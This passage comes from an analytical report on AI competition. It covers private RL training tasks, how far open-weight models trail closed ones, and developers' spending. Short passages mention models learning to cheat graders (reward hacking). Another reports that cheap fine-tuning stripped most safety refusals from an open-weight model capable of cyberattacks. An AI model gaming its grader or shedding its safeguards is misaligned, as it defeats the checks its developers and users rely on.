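Pan and colleagues argue that SWE-1.7's gains challenge the idea of a "post-training ceiling", a point after which more RL brings little. The 12-point gain on FrontierCode supports them. SWE-2 then gained only half as much on the same test, despite having three times as many environments. Perhaps Moonshot's own RL had left less to gain. Cognition's grading of SWE-2 is another possible reason, because it did not aim only at higher scores. Each attempt received

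R = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters. With λ at 0.1, a success that costs 2 units is worth 0.8. Some of the training therefore went into making answers cheaper, and Cognition reports that SWE-2 costs 64 per cent less than Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode.

FrontierCode is Cognition's own test, and the company says it based both the test and the training on the same principles of good software engineering. A model trained to follow Cognition's view of good engineering has an advantage on a test that reflects that view, even if it never saw any of the answers.

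The test is also small. Cognition's analysis of SWE-2's behaviour used 100 tasks with three runs each. If the scores come from the same runs, the standard error of a score near 50 per cent could be as much as

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 points. The difference of 0.9 points between SWE-2 and Fable 5.1 is therefore no evidence that either is better. SWE-2's gain over its base is more believable, because it gained between 4 and 6 points on all four tests.

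The change of base model made a larger difference than Cognition's training did. Without any training by Cognition, Kimi K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four tests. On DeepSWE, SWE-1.7 scored 37.7 per cent, Kimi K3 scored 68.5 and SWE-2 scored 73.0, so the new base added about 31 points and Cognition's RL added 4.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the same month Cognition launched SWE-1.7. A company's private tasks may keep their value when a better base appears, but a model trained on them can fall behind almost immediately.

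Kimi K3 has almost three times as many parameters as SWE-1.7's base, but Moonshot also trained it with RL for coding agents. The scores don't separate the effects of the two, so they don't establish that pretraining compute produced the 31 points.

### Bridgewater: one company's judgement

Bridgewater wanted a model to help decide which documents its investors should read. Its researchers describe the project in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026. They chose six tasks, including judging whether a news article is relevant to a senior investment professional and finding where the boilerplate begins in an email. Bridgewater's investors decided what counted as a correct answer.

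The researchers first bought labels from vendors who used non-experts. Many of the labels were wrong, so models trained on them did poorly. Having experts check every label would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the vendors' labels, tested it on the same documents, and sent experts only the cases where the model disagreed with the label. They reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the example is either difficult or mislabeled.

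| Model | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Frontier models with simple prompts | About 50 |
| Best frontier model with improved prompts | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B after standard RL | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B after the final training method | 84.7 |

The final model made 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost about one-fourteenth as much to run. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies the frontier model as GPT-5.5.

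This lead required changes to the training method as well as good labels. With the standard RL method, the Qwen model was nearly 5 points behind the best prompted frontier model. The researchers then trained on batches from one task at a time in rotation, used a different formula for updating the weights, and penalised the model for drifting too far from the best earlier version of itself. Removing any one of these changes from the final method lowered the score by 10 to 13 points. All three techniques are public, so the private part of Bridgewater's advantage was the data.

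The comparison is somewhat unequal because the frontier models received written instructions, while the Qwen model trained on labelled examples. The researchers do not report testing a closed model fine-tuned on the same labels, which might have done better still. The scores come from an internal evaluation, as The Decoder points out, and Thinking Machines sells the training service that Bridgewater used.

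This case complicates premise 2 because the valuable private data belonged to a customer, and the frontier developers didn't have it. A larger frontier model might do better at these tasks, but it has no obvious way to learn one hedge fund's unwritten preferences.

### How far the gains carry over

A useful way to compare these results is the share of the gap to a closed rival that the extra training closed:

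share closed = (result − base) / (rival − base)

By this measure, Composer 2 closed 91 per cent of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on CursorBench. On Terminal-Bench, it closed 75 per cent in Cursor's set-up, but only 45 per cent using the scores Moonshot and OpenAI reported for their own models.

SWE-2 shows the contrast more sharply. It scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4. That closed 64 per cent of the gap to GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode but only 16 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, because Kimi K3 had started 36 points behind there. SWE-2 also scored 10 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, on Terminal-Bench 4, though it scored above that model on the other three tests.

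Cognition's choice of test can't be the whole explanation, since SWE-2 beat both of its closed rivals on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Cognition did not write. But Kimi K3 and all the closed models in Cognition's comparison scored between 88 and 92 per cent on that test, so it could barely separate them. The large gap on Terminal-Bench 4 could arise because a harder test exposes differences in ability that an easier one hides, or because developers have had less time to build practice tasks that resemble a newer test. Which it is matters to a regulator, because only the first explanation would mean that the closed models are much more capable in general.

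Results also change when a competitor chooses the test. Composer 2 had beaten Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, but Pan and colleagues report that Composer 2.5 scored 25.6 per cent on FrontierCode, 21 points below Opus 4.8 and below even the unmodified Kimi K2.7. This suggests that much of what Cursor's model learned was specific to the kind of work Cursor trained and tested it on. It is not evidence that the training made the model worse, because Composer 2.5 started from the older Kimi K2.5.

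Premise 3 therefore looks too strong for narrow fields. A company with good tasks of its own can train an open-weight model to perform close to the frontier in its speciality, and Bridgewater's model surpassed the frontier. None of the three companies tried to match the frontier developers in every field, and SWE-2 was well behind the frontier on the hardest coding test.

### What the private tasks contributed

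None of the three companies reports also training its base model on public tasks with the same method for comparison. Cursor varied the amount of pretraining in its experiment with a smaller model, and Bridgewater varied the training method.

For coding, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 come closest to such a comparison, because they share a base model and Composer 2.5 trained on far more synthetic tasks. But Cursor also added a training technique for Composer 2.5 that inserts a short hint where the model went wrong and trains the model to act as it would have with the hint. Any difference between the two models could come from this technique.

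Bridgewater's failed attempt with the vendors' labels is also informative, although the researchers give no score for it. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own edition of the article, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels". For these six tasks, that explanation is almost true by definition, because the labels record the judgement of Bridgewater's investors and nobody else has them. Coding is different, because anyone can check whether a program passes its tests. Public coding tasks of the same quality might have worked just as well for Cursor and Cognition.

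### Cursor's move to a model of its own

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it already had a realistic training environment, a private evaluation and a large collection of tasks. According to premise 2, these assets are decisive, but Cursor still wanted much more compute. Its announcement of the model said that it was working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute. The two companies planned to use Colossus 2, a data centre with the equivalent of a million H100 chips. If Composer 2.5 took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model would take about 2 × 10²⁶, which a million H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could complete in about six days.

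SpaceX then bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). The plan to train from scratch suggests that Cursor expected its tasks to be more useful with a bigger base model than Kimi K2.5. Cursor's researchers had already written that Composer 2 was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability.

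Cursor also had a political reason to stop relying on Moonshot. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Cursor's developer, Anysphere, told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" these models because of geopolitical risk, though it had made no decision and set no timetable. The committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to adopt and very expensive to remove. They were making a case about national security, not measuring where capability comes from, but some of their evidence bears on that question.

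In the ranking that the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). An American company that wants the strongest open base model therefore depends on Chinese developers to keep publishing. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If new Chinese models became unavailable, followers could still train on their private tasks, but only with ageing base models, which Cognition's results suggest would be a serious handicap.

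The origin of a follower's model can also be hard to establish. The committees found that Composer 2's Chinese base model became public only after an outside developer identified it. A regulator who wanted to add the base model's compute to the follower's would first have to identify that model.

The committees' most worrying example, which involved very little training, is Zhipu's newest open-weight model. They report that it can build complete cyberattacks without human help. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of their figures, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. This required neither a private collection of tasks nor much compute, because the dangerous ability was already in the weights that anyone could download.

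## Observation of released models: how far open-weight models trail

Followers such as Cursor, Cognition and Bridgewater depend on open-weight models from other developers. Analysts usually measure how far those models trail the closed frontier by the time between a closed model reaching a test score and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates of this lag range from about six weeks to ten months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test and method.

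### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it and subtract the dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 93 days. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

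When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. No better open-weight model came out over the next 29 days, so the lag grew by 29 days. Suppose that open developers release a new best model every 90 days, each 60 days behind the frontier at release. The lag climbs from 60 to 150 days and then drops back, so its average is 105. For the same models, an analyst who measures the lag at release will report two months, while one who averages it over every day will report three and a half.

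Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open-weight model on its general index and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the underlying benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this lenient rule and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the closed model's.

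A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an evaluator that measures the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If this length doubles every D months for closed models, and they are ahead by a factor of k, then

lag = D × log₂ k

By Mozilla's figures, closed models lead by a factor of 1.74 and double in ability every 5.5 months, so open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. If closed models doubled every four months instead, the same factor would mean a lag of only 3.2 months, even though open-weight models would be no closer in ability.

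Mozilla also finds that open-weight models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and Epoch AI's index does not show the gap closing. The average gap on that index was about 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 8 points in its May 2026 analysis.

### The estimates

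Two government bodies run their own tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), with older closed models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, then published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results for cyber tasks and for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture from photographs.

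| Source | Date | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months |
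| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | METR task lengths | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index over time | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

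Many of these estimates draw on the same benchmarks and the same few Chinese models, so they are not independent. They also differ on the trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber tasks was narrowing, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew by a month.

### Why they differ

Kimi K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) put it about 1.5 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Raschka's figure for the same model is 95 days. Kimi K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 per cent of Artificial Analysis's main index. Epoch AI's index includes the very hard mathematics of FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

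The rule for matching scores made less difference. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker one, GPT-5.3 Codex, and 4.4 months counting from the stronger one, GPT-5.4 Pro. Trend lines through the whole history of American and Chinese models give a lag of 6.1 months. They are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, but they would hide a real break in the trend.

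Developers' knowledge of the tests probably matters more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it matched only GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look worse.

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

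p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

V4 Pro's ability is 800, Opus 4.6's is 999 and GPT-5.5's is 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent.

The gap varies across individual tests. V4 Pro scored within 5 points of Opus 4.6, or above it, on a public test of fixing software, a public set of science questions and three mathematics competitions. It was 16 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, and 17 behind on a largely private set of abstract puzzles. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern, scoring 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public software test and 19 behind on PortBench.

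Secrecy is only part of the explanation. V4 Pro was also an estimated 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on public hacking challenges that DeepSeek did not include in its report. The mathematics competitions could hardly have shown a gap, since all the leading models scored above 90 per cent. CAISI may find a longer lag partly because its tests are harder and less familiar.

Lambert suggests that RL helps explain this, because Chinese developers can currently keep up on a benchmark if someone can build a practice environment that mirrors it. Lambert expects them to have more difficulty with newer, more private kinds of task, such as accounting, law and healthcare, but admits that evidence on these fields is very limited. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional office work, which implies that it would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Kimi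 K3 came first on a test of building website interfaces.

Even within one field, the lag depends on the kind of task. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

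A lag measured in months can miss a large gap in the most advanced capabilities. According to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test with 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Nobody can yet say how many months that difference represents, because that depends on when an open-weight model closes it.

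### Old benchmarks and new eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to any single trend line. They argue that every benchmark belongs to the era it was designed in, because developers train towards it until the best models score near the top, and people then stop paying attention to it. The article divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, and compares models only on the benchmarks of their own era.

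In Cloutier and colleagues' account, a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. In each era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only two halvings across three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of models was subjective. By the time open-weight models match an era's first closed model, the leaders have usually released better ones, so faster catching up need not mean a smaller gap to the current frontier.

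The objection is still a good one when applied to premise 3. If leads are long at the start of an era and short at the end, an average lag combines a period when private techniques matter a lot with one when they matter little. Lambert estimates that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. A regulator who relied on last year's benchmarks might see the gap closing just as the leaders opened a new one in capabilities those benchmarks don't measure.

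### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates count from the date a developer releases a model, or at least publishes its scores. Developers finish models earlier than that and sometimes withhold the best ones. According to scaling01, for example, Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it through its Glasswing project on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch AI's scale at 161, almost the same as that of Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June.

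An open-weight model that reaches this level will therefore appear 105 days closer to the frontier if an analyst counts from Fable 5's release rather than from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched, so 105 days is an upper bound here. Open developers also finish their models before publishing them, so the true lag exceeds the lag between releases only by the difference between the two developers' delays. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add about a month.

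Mythos Preview did not affect the measured lag of Kimi K3, which scored well below it, but it did change the forecast of how long open-weight models would take to reach the frontier. From the trend lines, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. That date now looks too late. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 when its weights came out in November, seven months after the launch of Mythos Preview. However, the two calculations use different indexes, and Kimi K3 had looked much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index than on Epoch AI's.

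### What a lag of a few months implies for premise 3

Open developers also run RL on a large scale, so comparing released models does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The lag therefore does not measure how much the leaders gain from their private tasks. Zhipu states in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The company reports a 50 per cent improvement on its own coding benchmark and more than double the score on tests of exploiting software flaws, and says that cyber ability developed faster than it had expected.

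The figures are Zhipu's own, but Epoch AI's cyber index also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. This is good evidence for premise 1 but fits poorly with premise 3, because a company outside the leading laboratories made large gains from its own post-training. The lag is also a poor measure of a model's danger. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, though six or seven months behind, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

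The developers in these comparisons also differ somewhat from the rivals that premise 3 describes, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu pretrain their own models. A company that downloads one of those models starts roughly as far behind the frontier as the model's developer, and may then narrow the gap in its own speciality, as Cursor and Cognition did in coding.

A steady lag could mean that followers copy quickly, but a steady ratio of compute would produce one as well. Suppose that open developers always train with 1/r of the leaders' compute and that the same methods are available to everyone. If compute multiplied by efficiency grows G-fold a year, then

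lag in months = 12 × ln r / ln G

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, and Mertens and colleagues found shared efficiency gains of about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a G of roughly 15. At that rate, a tenfold difference in compute would produce a constant lag of about ten months. A four-month lag would require only a 2.5-fold difference, and CAISI's figure of eight months would require about a sixfold difference.

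The actual difference seems to be larger. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, with low confidence, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the general index less than six months later. Shared progress over those months would have cut the compute required by a little under half, so Moonshot did far better than this simple model predicts. (The estimate for Kimi K2.5 is also nearly twice that for the original Kimi K2. If it is right, the total for Cursor's Composer 2.5 was closer to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP than to 2.0 × 10²⁵.)

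Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, was likewise surprised that the closed models' margin had not grown, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research. Copying, Moonshot's own methods, training aimed at public benchmarks, or an error in the estimate for GPT-5 may each explain part of this. If the lags are as long as those in CAISI's tests, there is less to explain, because a sixfold difference in compute would be enough to produce them without any private tasks.

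Amazon's Ergo complicates an explanation based on compute alone. It was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, yet Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses and could presumably have matched Moonshot's compute. But without knowing how much compute Amazon used for Ergo, no one can attribute the difference to Moonshot's data or methods.

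## Interviews and company accounts: what developers buy and who earns the money

Developers buy many of their private tasks from other companies, and some of the people who make, sell and use these tasks have described the trade. Company accounts show how much developers spend on tasks compared with chips, and who receives the money.

For their Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, all anonymous. Most of the people they quote are founders of companies that build environments or researchers at newer AI companies, and few work at frontier laboratories. A sample like this can show that something happens, or that people with no reason to coordinate give similar prices, but not a reliable average, the size of the market, or whether bought tasks are what put the leaders ahead. The sellers often don't know either, and one founder could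 not tell whether customers used the company's environments for RL or to collect good solutions for fine-tuning.

A second account, SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), describes what each large developer buys, though Kourabi and Patel present much of this as their belief rather than as documented fact. Their account also overlaps with Barber and Denain's, which takes one of its prices from SemiAnalysis.

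### Who builds the tasks

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups that sell environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Older data companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples, now sell environments as well. Developers use them mainly because they can staff a large project quickly. Developers also have their own teams building environments, and some work with software companies, which know their own products better than outsiders do.

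For coding, much of the first stage is automatic. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started from 450,000 proposed changes to some 30,000 openly licensed projects. It includes only the 21,336, just under 5 per cent, that a project's own tests could confirm. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so a follower can build a collection of useful size from public material. Private code still costs money, and Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying defunct startups just to turn their unpublished code into tasks.

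Checks like these show that a task can be solved, but not that the grader is hard to fool. One founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against reward hacking took many rounds of testing. A solution that passes without cheating can still be poor, because a clumsy fix and an elegant one may pass the same tests. Outside coding, the environment is often faulty. A researcher at one laboratory complained that most copies of websites are useless because they are hastily made and full of bugs.

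Several interviewees said finding experts was easy enough but managing them was hard. Someone has to check that the contractors aren't asking a language model to write the tasks, and that each task is difficult for the right reason. One founder said the company could earn more if it could produce tasks faster at the required quality.

If quality control is the scarce part, premise 2 needs revising, because the valuable private asset is then partly an organisation that can keep producing good tasks. A rival that obtains a finished collection of tasks doesn't get that organisation, and the collection will stop being useful as the rival's models improve.

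### Prices and exclusive contracts

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Several interviewees agreed on the range for a single task, but the $300,000 figure comes from one person. One copied product can support hundreds of tasks, which makes that price more reasonable. Spread over 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to each. Developers can also reuse the copy with later models and write harder tasks for it. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites.

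Two founders independently reported the same premium for exclusive use. It is more simply explained by the sales a supplier gives up than by the market value of a private lead. A supplier that could sell the same environment to four or five laboratories has to charge a single buyer four or five times as much to earn the same revenue.

If a shared environment costs $100,000 and exclusive use costs $400,000, a buyer that chooses exclusive use thinks keeping the environment from rivals is worth at least $300,000. Kourabi and Patel say most of the startups sell under exclusive contracts. This supports premise 2 more directly than anything in the interviews. It shows that developers believe secrecy helps them, though they could be wrong.

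The same belief may explain why developers are moving the work in-house. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently. A developer with its own team avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and doesn't have to tell outsiders what it plans to train on next. Scale AI was among the largest data contractors until Meta absorbed most of it. Several laboratories then largely stopped using it so that Meta would not learn which data they wanted most.

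The large developers buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers than Anthropic, spends more on data overall and is building its own team of human experts. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants enough competing suppliers to turn some kinds of environment into a cheap commodity. If so, it can't be counting on those kinds for a lasting advantage. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its own products, such as Docs and Sheets, but Kourabi and Patel expect internal politics to slow its use of that knowledge in training.

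### How a small cost can hold up training

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next twelve months. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's own spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A billion dollars would be about 2.5 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the environments budget was reported a year earlier and the compute figure includes serving customers as well as research.

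Within RL, tasks are a much larger share of the cost. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. A $2,000 task would then account for 45 per cent of the combined cost of task and compute, and a $200 task for 8 per cent. Mechanize has an interest in this comparison because it makes expensive tasks look like good value.

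The argument still works if the true figure is somewhat lower. Suppose that half of a batch of $200 tasks turn out to be broken or easy to cheat on, against one in twenty of a batch of $2,000 tasks. If the developer discovers this only after training, each usable task has cost

(200 + 2,400) / 0.5 = $5,200

from the cheap batch and

(2,000 + 2,400) / 0.95 ≈ $4,630

from the expensive one. A tenfold higher price has saved money. The example also leaves out the worst effect of a bad task, which is that the model learns to cheat.

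An input can take a small part of the budget and still limit progress, because a budget shows what the input costs, not how hard it is to produce more of it. More chips don't help if there is nothing suitable to train on, and more money doesn't quickly produce people who can write and check good tasks.

A follower with a smaller model faces a different balance. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert computation into money with

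cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer actually achieves. Take a model the size of Kimi K2 and give it 64 attempts of 50,000 tokens at a task, ten times over. That takes about 8.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 10 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, the bill is about $46, and even at 1 per cent utilisation it is only $460.

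For this follower, a $1,000 task costs more than the compute needed to learn from it. Mechanize's $2,400 must refer to much larger models, longer attempts or more attempts. The price of tasks is therefore a proportionally bigger obstacle for followers than for leaders, which supports premise 3. Shared environments, which cost a quarter or a fifth as much as exclusive ones, reduce this obstacle, as do the discounted second-hand environments that Lambert describes.

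### Experiments take most of the research compute

Besides acquiring tasks, a developer has to find out which methods work before it can train a leading model. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of released models. The rest went to small-scale trials, synthetic data, failed runs and unreleased models.

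For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research compute from documents the two companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from published details of the models, using the formula above with utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Because companies pay for compute before they release the resulting models, they matched each year of spending with models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

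| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | $27 million | $189 million |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's total covers only rented chips, so its true share may be lower. Final runs would take a larger share if measured in FLOP instead of money, because researchers tend to use chips less efficiently in experiments than in a long final run.

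Even so, the spending gap between the companies is wider for experiments than for final runs. OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as the two Chinese companies on final runs, and 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The figures cover different periods, but OpenAI's research spending nearly doubled in 2025, so the gap would probably be larger over the same months.

A regulator who looks only at the training compute of finished models will miss most of this difference. That supports premise 5, but not quite for the reason the argument gives, because much of what the regulator misses is experimental compute, not private tasks.

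The faster experimental results get out, the shorter the advantage they give. A follower that knew everything OpenAI had learned in 2024 might in principle have trained the same models for about $480 million instead of $5 billion. The $480 million is a lower limit because the follower would still need to make some of its own synthetic data. Denain and Wu reason that followers who learn from the leaders should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

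Access to chips limits how many experiments anyone can run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic probably had more than a million. Google owned about a quarter of the chips sold worldwide, but around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud division, so its AI laboratory may have had no more compute than OpenAI. A company that owns many chips may therefore give only some of them to its model builders, which could partly explain why Amazon's Ergo trails Moonshot's models.

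### Where the money goes

Anthropic's accounts show one developer's finances in unusual detail. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from the filing as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

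| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | About $9.8 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19 per cent | 15 per cent |

Anthropic's spending on compute had been falling relative to its revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The ratio rose again in the third quarter of 2026 because the company needed more chips at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo 2026) quotes the company as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The $567 million loss also includes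 $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's position is still exposed. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, which suggests that competitors can already put pressure on prices. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that half of this falls due before the end of 2030. Customers have not made matching commitments to Anthropic. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company as saying in the filing that its revenue depends mainly on usage and that long-term contracts don't cover much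 of it.

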